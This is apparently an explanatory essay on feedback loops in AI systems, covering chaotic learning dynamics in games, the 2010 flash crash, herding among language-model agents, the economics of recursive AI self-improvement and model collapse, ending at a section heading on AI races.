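Game theorists call the balance point a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Players don't always reach it, although economists often assume they will. *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game* (Wang, Xu and Zhou, 2014) reports persistent cycles in groups of people in the laboratory. Thinking about the other players does not necessarily stop the cycling. In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* (Frey and Goldstone, 2013), groups still cycled in a similar game that rewarded people for thinking exactly one step ahead of their group.

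### Chaos in learning

Cycles are predictable, but a small change to the game can make learning unpredictable. In *Chaos in learning a simple two-person game*, Sato, Akiyama and Farmer (2002) had two players learn rock-paper-scissors by the replicator equation, each responding to the other. With the usual payoffs, their strategies followed regular patterns. They then changed the payoffs for ties, so that one player gained 0.5 and the other lost 0.5. They started the first player at 50 per cent rock, between 1 and 5 per cent paper, and the rest scissors. With 1 per cent paper, the largest Lyapunov exponent was 0.062, which means that small differences doubled about every 11 units of time. With 4 per cent it was 0.012, and with 5 per cent it was almost zero, so learning in the same game could be chaotic or regular depending on the starting strategies.

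This chaos does not lower the players' long-run average payoffs, which are the same as at the equilibrium. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* describes a more worrying case, in which agents with closely aligned interests share common resources. When their behavior is chaotic, they persistently fail to coordinate and do worse on average than at the equilibrium.

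Rock-paper-scissors has only three moves. Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, gave each of two players 50 moves and drew the payoffs at random. Each player keeps a score Q for every move and updates it after each round:

Q → (1 − α)Q + latest payoff

The player chooses each move with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the move's score and β measures how strongly the player favours moves with high scores. The rate of forgetting is α. If α is 0.01, a payoff loses half its weight after about 69 rounds.

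In Galla and Farmer's study, the players' strategies usually settled down when the players forgot quickly and one player's gain was nearly the other's loss. When the players remembered for a long time and their payoffs were less strongly opposed, their strategies usually ended up cycling or changing chaotically. In the most complex cases, a player could be almost certain to choose a move at one time and have a probability of 10⁻⁷² of choosing it at another. The payoffs changed in bursts with quiet periods between them, much as market prices do. Galla and Farmer suggest that such bursts may be a general property of complicated games, but the resemblance alone does not show that learning causes the bursts in real markets.

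Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, extended the model to p players. For games with very many moves and unrelated payoffs, they derived a condition for learning to settle at a single stable fixed point:

α/β > √(e(p − 1))

Here e is 2.718. The threshold is 1.6 for two players, 4.9 for ten and 16 for a hundred, so larger groups settle only if their players forget faster or respond less strongly. When payoffs are opposed, most of the unstable region is chaotic. Sanders and colleagues conclude that chaos is the norm in complicated competitive games with many players. They could check the formula by simulation only for up to five players, because a game with ten players and ten moves each needs 100 billion random payoffs. With five players and four moves each, learning settled in some cases where the theory predicted it would not.

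### What the chaos depends on

The result about large groups depends on how the players' sensitivity is scaled. In a random game with many players, each move's payoff is an average over a huge number of combinations of the others' moves, so all moves earn nearly the same. Sanders and colleagues assume that players become more sensitive to compensate, and the β in their formula is this rescaled sensitivity. If sensitivity instead stays fixed and each player has ten moves, going from two players to three shrinks the payoff differences between moves by a factor of 3.2 but raises the threshold by a factor of only 1.4. By the same formula, adding the third player then makes the group more stable.

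The outcome also depends on how well the players' interests align. If their interests are similar, the model has several stable fixed points instead of chaos, and the starting point determines which one they reach. Real interactions also have more structure than randomly drawn payoffs. In some games, a single quantity rises whenever any one player improves its own payoff. *Cycle structure of best-response dynamics in random bimatrix games* (2026) cites a proof that players who keep moving towards their best response in such a game converge quickly from almost every starting point.

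Large adjustments can undo this. Sharing traffic between two roads is a game of that kind, and according to *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics*, chaos is almost unavoidable there if the players remember everything and adjust in large enough steps. If they discount the past, their behaviour can become predictable again. In *Replicator-mutator dynamics of Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, Chakraborty, Agarwal and Chakraborty (2023) found that random mistakes also sometimes suppress chaos and lead players to the equilibrium.

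Other learning rules can also fail to converge. Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer (2017), in *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games*, counted cycles of best replies, such as the one in which paper is the best reply to rock, scissors to paper, and rock to scissors. The relative size of these cycles explained over 75 per cent of the variation in how often several well-known learning rules failed to converge.

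### The flash crash of 2010

The best-documented real case involves feedback between trading programs much simpler than today's AI. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in roughly 15 minutes, according to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), though other accounts say 30 minutes. The Dow Jones index fell to about 9 per cent below its opening level, and the market recovered most of the loss within the hour.

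The staffs of the two US market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, reconstructed the events in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The main steps were these:

1. On an already nervous day, a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. They were worth $4.1 billion. As WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* explains, the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.
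2. High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the contracts. They soon began to sell them, often to one another.
3. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster.
4. Other buyers withdrew. The price fell by about 3 per cent in four minutes, and the fall spread to shares.

Steps 2 and 3 form a reinforcing loop, and the 9 per cent rule gives a rough threshold for it. If each contract the program sold led to m contracts of trading in the next minute, the program would respond by selling 0.09m more contracts. The loop could sustain itself only if m were above 11. The same program would have been much safer on a quiet day with few resales.

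FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program sold about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. In those minutes all long-term sellers, including the program, sold a net 80,000 contracts, and long-term buyers took only 50,000. Other traders had to absorb the remaining 30,000, and many of them did not want to hold contracts for long.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, uses records of every E-mini transaction to examine the role of high-frequency traders, whose trading pattern did not change when prices fell. An earlier version of the study, which sorted over 15,000 accounts into six groups, concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile by their response to the heavy selling. The same way of trading did little harm on ordinary days, so testing each program on such a day would not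 have revealed the danger it posed when selling was unusually heavy.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased, buyers returned and the price began to recover. The pause was a balancing loop, because a rapid fall triggered it and it gave buyers time to act before the price fell further. The market might have recovered without the pause, and one event is not enough to rule that out. But the original program kept selling until 2:51, so the recovery did not depend on stopping it.

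Regulators later extended trading pauses to individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes the rule, which stops trading in a share for five minutes if its price moves 10 per cent within five minutes.

The crash was a runaway loop, with no evidence of chaos. Hammond and colleagues discuss runaway loops, chaos, cycles and sudden shifts as "destabilising dynamics" that could arise among AI agents. One of their examples is an auction whose rules make it best for each bidder to bid what the item is worth to them. Automated bidders that learn from one another may never settle on those bids, and in that case the auction loses the property its designers chose it for. When they wrote in 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaos in frontier AI systems. They noted that most of the research concerned small abstract games and simple learning algorithms.

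### Herding among language models

Most language models used as agents do not learn from each round of a game, because their parameters stay fixed between releases. They can still form a feedback loop by reading one another's output, as the AI committees did.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger experiment that tests whether language models follow the crowd. It adapts Music Lab, a well-known study in which people chose among unfamiliar songs. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. The agents had different invented backgrounds and musical tastes.

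Hashemi and colleagues ran 17 separate "worlds" for each of 13 models, with 168,480 agents in all. In one world per model, 1,440 agents chose songs without seeing what others had recommended. In eight worlds, 720 agents per world saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. The other eight worlds also had 720 agents each, who saw the same counts with the songs sorted by them. All recommendation counts started at zero in every world.

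Seeing the counts changed the result for all 13 models. On average, each world's recommendations departed from the independent ones about nine times as much as in the human study when agents saw only the counts, and four times as much when the list was sorted. Worlds with the same model and songs also produced different winners. When the list was sorted, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did, and this held for all 13 models.

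An urn that contains one red and one blue ball works in a similar way. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The share of red balls settles, so the process is not chaotic. But it can settle almost anywhere, and the first few random draws have the largest lasting effect on where.

People in the original study partly corrected their early mistakes. In 15 of 16 human worlds, later choices agreed better with independent opinion than earlier ones had. The language models showed no such consistent trend, and with the sorted list the average change was close to zero. Longer runs might still have shown a correction.

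The comparison with people is rough, because the human participants listened to songs by real bands and downloaded them, while the models read lyrics. The differences between models are more reliable, since all of them did the same task. Models that reason before answering herded less, and so did models with higher scores on a general test of ability. With the sorted list, the rank correlation between ability and departure from independent choices was −0.85, and three reasoning models were slightly more predictable than people. The best current models are more capable than these, so they may herd less on such a simple task, but in the experiment less herding did not bring reliable self-correction.

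How much models herd also depends on the task. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) reports experiments by the US Federal Reserve in which language-model traders herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. A trader may have good private evidence about an asset's value, but the list of songs had no right answer. The same survey cites a study in which models copied analysts' ratings that appeared in their context. Neither result supports a general rule that AI agents follow the crowd more than people do.

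Cascades can also be predictable. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) measured how likely a single agent was to share a post, given how many contacts it had and how many of them had already shared it. Simulations using these probabilities closely reproduced the cascades in whole networks of agents. Leaving out the number of contacts made the predictions worse, especially in networks where some agents had many more contacts than others. Testing agents one at a time can therefore reveal a danger to the group, provided the tests reproduce the social information the agents will see.

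### Does interaction create new behaviour?

In *Interaction Creates Dynamical AI Behavior Absent in Isolation*, Li, Huo and Johnson (2026) connected two identical copies of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Each run lasted 200 rounds, and a program sorted the output of every round into failed text, a category called D, or other text. A copy produced D in about 4 per cent of rounds on its own and about 25 per cent when it received messages from the other copy, although the sender still produced almost none. When the copies read each other's messages, both produced much more D.

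This is less surprising given a control experiment in which recorded messages from a third copy had about the same effect as a live partner. The change therefore required only a different input, not feedback between the two copies. The listening copy also failed to produce text far less often than the sender, by about 60 percentage points at the lower of two temperatures, but the difference in D remained when Li and colleagues excluded failed rounds. Their result is good evidence that a model tested alone may behave differently when it receives another model's messages. It provides little evidence about present-day agents, because GPT-2 has 124 million parameters and was not trained to follow instructions or avoid harm.

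Interaction can also make agents more confident in an opinion than any of them was at first. Pokharel and Dantu (2026), in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, arranged three copies of a model in a ring and asked them to diagnose a disease from its symptoms. Over five rounds, each agent saw its own last answer and one neighbour's, then revised its probabilities. Pokharel and Dantu ran ten cases three times with each of three models, for a total of 90 runs.

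In the usual models of opinion, people move towards an average of one another's views, so nobody's confidence can rise above the highest starting value. In many of these runs, the probability of the correct disease did. Pokharel and Dantu explain this by adding a hidden anchor b, an opinion towards which the agent keeps moving whatever its neighbour says:

new opinion = x − α(x − neighbour's opinion) − β(x − b)

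Suppose all three agents give the correct disease a probability of 0.5 and have anchors at 0.8. With β = 0.34, about the average value in the experiment, the probability rises to 0.60, 0.67 and 0.71 over the next three rounds. The anchor is a stable fixed point here, so this kind of feedback pulls the group towards a settled opinion.

An extra hidden quantity makes almost any model fit better, so Pokharel and Dantu estimated the anchors from two runs of each case and used them to predict the third. In the table, a score of 1 would mean a perfect prediction of the changes from round to round, and 0 would mean a prediction no better than guessing the average change every time.

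| Model | Averaging with neighbour | Pull towards first opinion | Pull towards hidden anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.13 | 0.12 | −0.94 |

The anchor predicts well only for Llama. For gpt-oss, it predicts much worse than the simpler equations. Even for Llama, the prediction was for another run of the same medical case, so the method does not forecast what a group will conclude about a new question. Three models in the same ring needed different equations, which is a reason not to choose one equation for "AI agents" in general.

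### From small games to deployed agents

The mathematics of learning games is useful for deciding what to check in deployed agents: whether their interests conflict, how strongly they respond, how long they remember and how often they adjust. Its thresholds, however, do not carry over. To place a group of deployed agents on Galla and Farmer's diagram, someone would have to measure their α and β, and these parameters may not exist for an agent that reads a long text and reasons about it. Even the estimates Galla and Farmer had for people, taken mostly from games with few moves, varied greatly between games. Hammond and colleagues list as an open question whether chaos in idealised learning rules extends to their real counterparts.

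Simulated markets are closer to practice, but not all of them show instability. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) describes a market in which language models replaced traders who bought and sold at random. As the share of language models rose, prices stayed closer to the asset's true value, because the models created a balancing loop by buying when the asset was cheap and selling when it was expensive. However, each simulated market contained only one family of models, and the result does not show how the models would react if they all misjudged the value in the same way.

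Evidence from real markets is missing. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a review of trading by language models, found no studies of the effect of large numbers of these agents on a market. None of the studies reviewed in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* recorded coordination between different firms' agents in a live market. Without such records, regulators might be unable to tell whether agents reacting to one another had caused a crash.

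### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Pauses have the best support from practice. The case for them is strongest where a runaway loop is fast and a short delay lets people or programs step in to counter it. A pause would do less for the song recommendations, because the misleading counts would still be there when the agents resumed. Pauses must also begin automatically. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) includes an automatic pause in its simulated market. If the price falls unusually fast within 60 seconds, the system freezes new orders for ten minutes without waiting for any language model to respond.

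Simple arithmetic shows why limiting how fast agents react can keep a system stable. Suppose that agents share two servers and prefer the less busy one. Server A has 60 per cent of them, 10 points more than an even split. If 22 points move to B, B has 12 points too many. If the agents react just as strongly in the next round, 26.4 points move back and A has 14.4 too many. The imbalance grows even though every agent that moves goes to the server that was less busy. If only half as many may move in each round, 11 points move at first and the imbalance drops to 1 point. Hammond and colleagues suggest similar rules for important AI systems, such as limiting the size and frequency of learning updates or preventing all agents from updating at once. Nobody has yet shown in a live system of language-model agents how strict such limits would have to be.

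The most direct remedy for herding is to collect independent judgements before agents see one another's choices. The song experiment supports this, since large groups of independent agents gave nearly the same result each time. Sorting the list by popularity moved results further from independent opinion in 12 of the 13 models. Letting agents examine 12 songs instead of four reduced the herding but did not remove it. The drawback of hiding agents' work from one another is that they cannot learn from it.

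Using diverse models is the least tested of the common proposals. It could plausibly help, because if a few models make the decisions for thousands of agents, many of those agents may sell at the same moment for the same reason. But in the committee experiments, mixing models without assigned roles made repeated discussions diverge faster than using one model did. Different models may avoid a shared error and still react to one another in unstable ways. Hashemi and colleagues used only one model in each population, so repeating their experiment with mixed populations would directly test whether diversity reduces herding.

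## Would AI that improves AI grow without limit?

Developers already use AI models to help build the next ones. This creates a reinforcing loop, in which better models speed up the research that produces their successors. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that machines able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, point out that the loop alone does not guarantee an explosion, because improvements may become harder to find. The outcome depends on the size of a few parameters.

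### The self-improvement equation

Economists who study growth often describe technical progress with this equation:

dA/dt = c·A^φ·R^λ

Here A is the level of AI technology, measured by the efficiency of its algorithms. If A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. R is research effort, and c sets the overall pace.

The parameter φ describes how past progress affects new progress. If φ is 1, a team of constant size improves A by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the percentage falls as A rises, because the team has already made the easy discoveries. The parameter λ describes how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they partly duplicate one another's work.

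Now suppose that AI can do all of the research. When A doubles, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so R grows in proportion to A. Replacing R with A and adjusting the constant c gives

dA/dt = c·A^(φ+λ)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c·A^(φ+λ−1). The rate falls as A rises if φ + λ is below 1, stays constant if the sum is 1, and rises if the sum is above 1. The table shows one case of each, all starting with A = 1 and a growth rate of 50 per cent a year.

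| Years | φ = 0, λ = 0.5 (sum 0.5) | φ = 0.5, λ = 0.5 (sum 1) | φ = 0.5, λ = 1 (sum 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 3.1 | 4.5 | 16 |
| 3.9 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 1,600 |
| 10 | 12 | 148 | – |

In the last column, A equals 1/(1 − t/4)², which becomes infinite after four years. The equation must stop holding before this finite-time singularity. No AI will grow without limit, because chips, electricity and the physics of computing all constrain it. The practical question is how far and how fast it would improve before reaching those limits.

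At first, a loop just above the threshold looks much like one just below it. After four years, A is 9.3 with a sum of 1.1, 7.4 with a sum of 1 and 6.2 with a sum of 0.9. With a sum of 1.1, the singularity comes only after 20 years. A loop below the threshold can also produce a burst of progress. If automation suddenly raises research effort tenfold and λ is 0.5, progress becomes about three times as fast before it begins to slow.

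*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses the threshold for self-amplifying growth as a reproduction number, like the one for an epidemic. On this view, such growth begins when the loop of AI improving AI becomes strong enough, rather than when AI reaches a particular level of intelligence.

### What slows the loop

Several balancing loops work against the reinforcing one. One is the growing difficulty of discovery, which the equation already includes through φ. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data, which brought a large gain that can't be repeated.

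Experiments also take time. Suppose a research project needs eight weeks of thinking and programming and two weeks of waiting for a test model to train. AI that did the first part instantly would make the project five times as fast. Greater intelligence would speed it up further only if the AI found a way to learn from shorter or fewer experiments.

Progress can also stall when AI improves only some parts of the process. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system whose total computation is the sum of two parts. If the parts need equal amounts of computation and AI eliminates almost all of one, the total falls by only about half. They expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the part that AI cannot improve limits further progress. They also list shortages of data, human labour and computing power as possible bottlenecks.

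### The dispute over compute

AI research needs people or AI systems to think of ideas, and computing power to test them. A "software-only" explosion would have to happen with a fixed stock of chips. Sceptics argue that a huge number of AI researchers would soon not have enough chips to run their experiments. Others reply that good researchers can choose their experiments better and learn more from small ones.

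Which side is right depends on a parameter called the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace compute. Suppose both matter equally and a company starts with one unit of each, which together produce one unit of research effort. If σ is 0.5 and compute stays at one unit, 100 units of thinking produce 1.98 units of research effort, and no amount of thinking can produce more than 2. If σ is 2, 100 units of thinking produce 30 units of research effort, and a million produce about 250,000.

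Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the threshold for an explosion depends on σ. If σ is above 1, the condition is still φ + λ > 1. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, so φ would have to exceed 1 by itself. If it did, human researchers could produce an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

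Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years, and the companies shifted towards compute. The estimate was 2.58, which suggests that thinking can replace compute easily. But researchers may need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and these became more expensive as the models grew. Counting such experiments instead of raw compute gave an estimate of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that thinking cannot replace experiments at all.

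The same 27 observations support opposite conclusions, depending on which equation is used. The data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Using the wrong constant fraction would not affect σ, but both estimates could be invalid if the true fraction changed over time.

Another approach is to estimate the threshold from past growth. If A grows at a steady rate, extra research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty of discovery, so (1 − φ) times the growth rate of A equals λ times the growth rate of R. Rearranging gives a ratio that researchers call r:

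r = (growth rate of A)/(growth rate of R) = λ/(1 − φ)

For φ below 1, r is above 1 exactly when φ + λ is above 1. Researchers can therefore test the condition by estimating r, without measuring φ and λ separately. Tadepalli lists earlier central estimates of 0.83 from computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 from computer vision, and 1.89 from language models. The ranges around the first three extend from below 1 to above 1.

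Tadepalli's own estimate relies mainly on the falling cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance, which determines how many AI researchers a company can run. Efficiency rose about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold, which gives an r of 1.07, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52.

Tadepalli's model has a second condition for an explosion. The share of research tasks AI can do must also grow fast enough, or the tasks left to people will slow the rest down. Recent progress meets this condition by a wider margin than the first, with a central value of 3.45 against a threshold of 1. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, but Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an explosion. The model does not settle the dispute over compute because it leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. A compute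 bottleneck would make an explosion less likely.

Tadepalli's r also depends on which inputs are counted. It falls from 1.07 to 0.84 if research effort includes chips as well as staff and has tripled each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume.

Some algorithms also work much better in large training runs than in small ones. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how this can inflate estimates of r. If a company discovers such an algorithm and then trains a much larger model, part of the algorithm's apparent gain comes from the extra compute. Davidson thinks the error is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. In an example with invented numbers and a yearly comparison, the correction lowers a gain of about 3.3-fold to 2.5-fold. That would reduce r by about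 a quarter, enough to turn an estimate of 1.2 into 0.9, so it matters how often companies make the comparison.

The estimates cluster around the threshold, and their margins of error are much larger than their distance from it. They make a software-only explosion plausible but cannot show that one will happen. The claim that limited compute must prevent one is equally uncertain, because it depends on which of Whitfill and Wu's two equations is right.

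### What the measured trends can reveal

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes half of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold each year. Public models reached up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks. Earlier METR figures cited by Tadepalli put the doubling time at 196 days for 2019–2025 and 131 days since 2023. Growth has therefore sped up, as it would if φ + λ were above 1.

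Other causes could produce the same pattern. Companies were adding chips and staff throughout this period, and Tadepalli uses an estimate that better algorithms account for only 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons. A new training method can also speed up progress once without making the loop self-sustaining. The research institute Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began to rise almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared. In a related analysis, it noted that the acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers.

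A time horizon is also not the same quantity as A in the equation. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, on which the best models improved linearly, by about 0.55 units a year. The time horizon is roughly an exponential function of that score, so the same progress is linear on this scale and roughly exponential in time horizon. Researchers can't infer anything about φ + λ from the shape of either curve unless they also know how its unit relates to research effort.

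Measurement errors make small changes in the trend hard to detect. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that doubling times changed by less than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Estimates for individual models can be much more uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In the earlier calculation, loops with sums of 0.9 and 1.1 differed by a factor of only 1.5 after four years.

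Algorithmic efficiency is closer to A, and Ho and colleagues estimated that it rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, developers need a sixth as much compute to reach the same performance a year later. If research inputs triple each year, a threefold gain in efficiency would make r equal to 1, and a sixfold gain makes it ln 6/ln 3, or 1.6. But Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates for large models, from 2.5-fold to tenfold a year, which imply values of r between 0.8 and 2.1.

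The ratio also becomes harder to interpret once AI does much of the research. If researchers count only staff, they underestimate the growth of R and so overestimate r. According to a July 2026 OpenAI report that Cunningham and colleagues cite, the share of the company's research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The formula also assumes steady growth, which may no longer hold.

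In December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave some support to both sides of the compute dispute. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that algorithmic progress had dominated recent growth in model capabilities, and that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. This counts against the idea that better models always require much larger training runs. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Both can be true, because a company may need to run an enormous number of experiments to find an algorithm that lets it train the final model with little compute.

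A more direct test is to measure how much each improvement in AI speeds up research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that the loop would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch's index raised research productivity by 15 per cent. For comparison, Anthropic engineers estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. The models had gained 16 points since Anthropic's coding tool appeared, so productivity rose by about 9 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is too high, which would put the loop even further below the threshold. But they also think the effect per point is growing, so the result does not rule out a self-sustaining loop soon.

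Independent evidence from inside the companies is limited. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR thought AI might be doubling the speed of AI progress at Anthropic, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative. Doubling the speed also would not show that the loop is self-sustaining, because that depends on how much the next improvement adds.

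Models remain weaker at some of the work research requires. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with data OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80 per cent success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Rapid growth on benchmarks may therefore raise R much less than it appears to.

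The clearest evidence for a self-sustaining loop would be progress that kept accelerating while a company's chips and staff stayed constant. Companies are unlikely to stop expanding for an experiment, but they could randomly assign extra compute to some research teams and extra staff to others, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much research AI performs and how companies divide their compute. Both figures would help researchers estimate R.

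### The day the population was to become infinite

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot of the University of Illinois published a paper in *Science* called *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had fitted estimates of world population over about two thousand years to the curve

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here t is the year. On the date in the title, the denominator reaches zero and the predicted population becomes infinite. The actual population on that date was about 8.3 billion.

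The curve fitted because population growth had long been a reinforcing loop. More people produced more inventions and more food, which allowed still more people to survive. On this curve the population grows at a rate almost proportional to its square, as A does in the self-improvement equation when φ + λ is 2.

It failed because one link in the loop changed. People had fewer children as they became richer and more educated and gained access to contraception. The average number of births per woman fell from about five in the 1960s to just over two. On the curve, the population growth rate would have kept rising, but it peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the 1960s and is now below 1 per cent.

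The error was hard to see in the population totals. The curve gave 3.6 billion people for 1975, when there were already 4.1 billion, and the real population stayed above the curve until the 1990s. For more than twenty years, anyone who compared only the totals would have concluded that the forecast was, if anything, too low. The falling growth rate and birth rate showed the problem much earlier. For AI, the equivalent check is whether better models still produce a proportional increase in research effort, and whether that effort still leads to improvements.

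### The dispute over AI 2027

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research in 2027. One of the models behind its timeline extrapolated METR's time horizons and gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling of the horizon takes 10 per cent less time than the one before.

The pseudonymous writer titotal objected in June 2025 that the choice of this curve largely determined the result. Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before: 4.05 months, 3.65 months and so on. The infinite series adds up to 4.5/(1 − 0.9), or 45 months, so the model reaches any time horizon, however long, in less than four years.

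Such a forecast hardly depends on how capable AI is today. The curve reaches automated programming in 29 months if AI needs ten more doublings, and in 40 months if it needs twenty, which means starting about a thousand times further away. With a constant doubling time, it would take 45 and 90 months. titotal also showed that several quite different curves fitted the few available data points.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and corrected errors in the model, but defended its assumption that the time horizon grows faster than exponentially. An AI that can do every task people can do, however long, has an infinite time horizon. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, growth must at some point become faster than exponential. Long tasks may also have much in common, so that going from one-year to two-year tasks requires fewer new skills than going from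 one-day to two-day tasks.

This reply is reasonable, but it supports only the claim that the curve will eventually bend upward. It doesn't support the claims that the bend has already begun or that each doubling is exactly 10 per cent shorter than the last. Faster growth since then isn't conclusive either, since a new training method or more compute could have caused it.

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released a new model that represents the feedback more explicitly, with separate parts for programming, experiments and the ability to choose promising research. It put the full automation of programming about three years later than the earlier model had, mainly because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. The group still relied on time horizons, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* quotes its view that METR's measure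 is "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The new model's assumptions are easier to dispute one by one, but the three-year change shows how much the date depends on them.

### A loop that loses information

AI can also get worse by learning from itself. In the simplest case, the "model" is a bell curve defined by its mean and its variance, which measures how widely the values are spread. Someone draws n values from the curve and uses their mean and variance to define the next model, which then produces the data for the one after it.

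The values in a sample lie closer, on average, to the sample's own mean than to the true mean. The calculated variance is therefore too small by an average factor of 1 − 1/n:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/n) × old variance

With n = 100, each generation loses 1 per cent of the variance on average. Half of the variance is gone after 69 generations and 63 per cent after 100. Rare values disappear first, because a small sample often contains none of them. Multiplying the variance estimate by n/(n − 1) corrects the average loss, but random errors still accumulate. Almost every run eventually shrinks towards a single value, a process researchers call model collapse.

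Ilia Shumailov and colleagues tested a real feedback loop in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained each version of a small language model on text produced by the previous one, and performance on real text deteriorated. When they kept 10 per cent of the original data in every generation, performance deteriorated much less.

Keeping some original data largely prevents collapse in the bell-curve example. If half of the 100 values in each generation come from the original source and half from the latest model, the expected variance settles at about 99 per cent of its original value instead of falling towards zero, because the original data pull each generation back towards the original distribution. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that adding new artificial data to the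 old data, instead of replacing the old data, also prevented collapse in several kinds of model.

Developers can also bring in outside information by checking what a model produces. If they keep only programs that pass a test or proofs that a computer has verified, the next model learns from the checks as well as from the previous model. Where no reliable check exists, developers depend more on original data.

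## Can AI races and damage to society be simulated?

Researchers can measure at least some of the quantities in models of AI self-improvement, such as the efficiency of algorithms. The quantities in models of society are much harder to measure, because there is no agreed unit for public trust or the strength of an institution. Some researchers have nevertheless written equations for races between AI developers and for the political response to AI. Others, including most of those who write about gradual social breakdown, describe feedback loops in words, without calculations.

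### A race in which developers copy what pays

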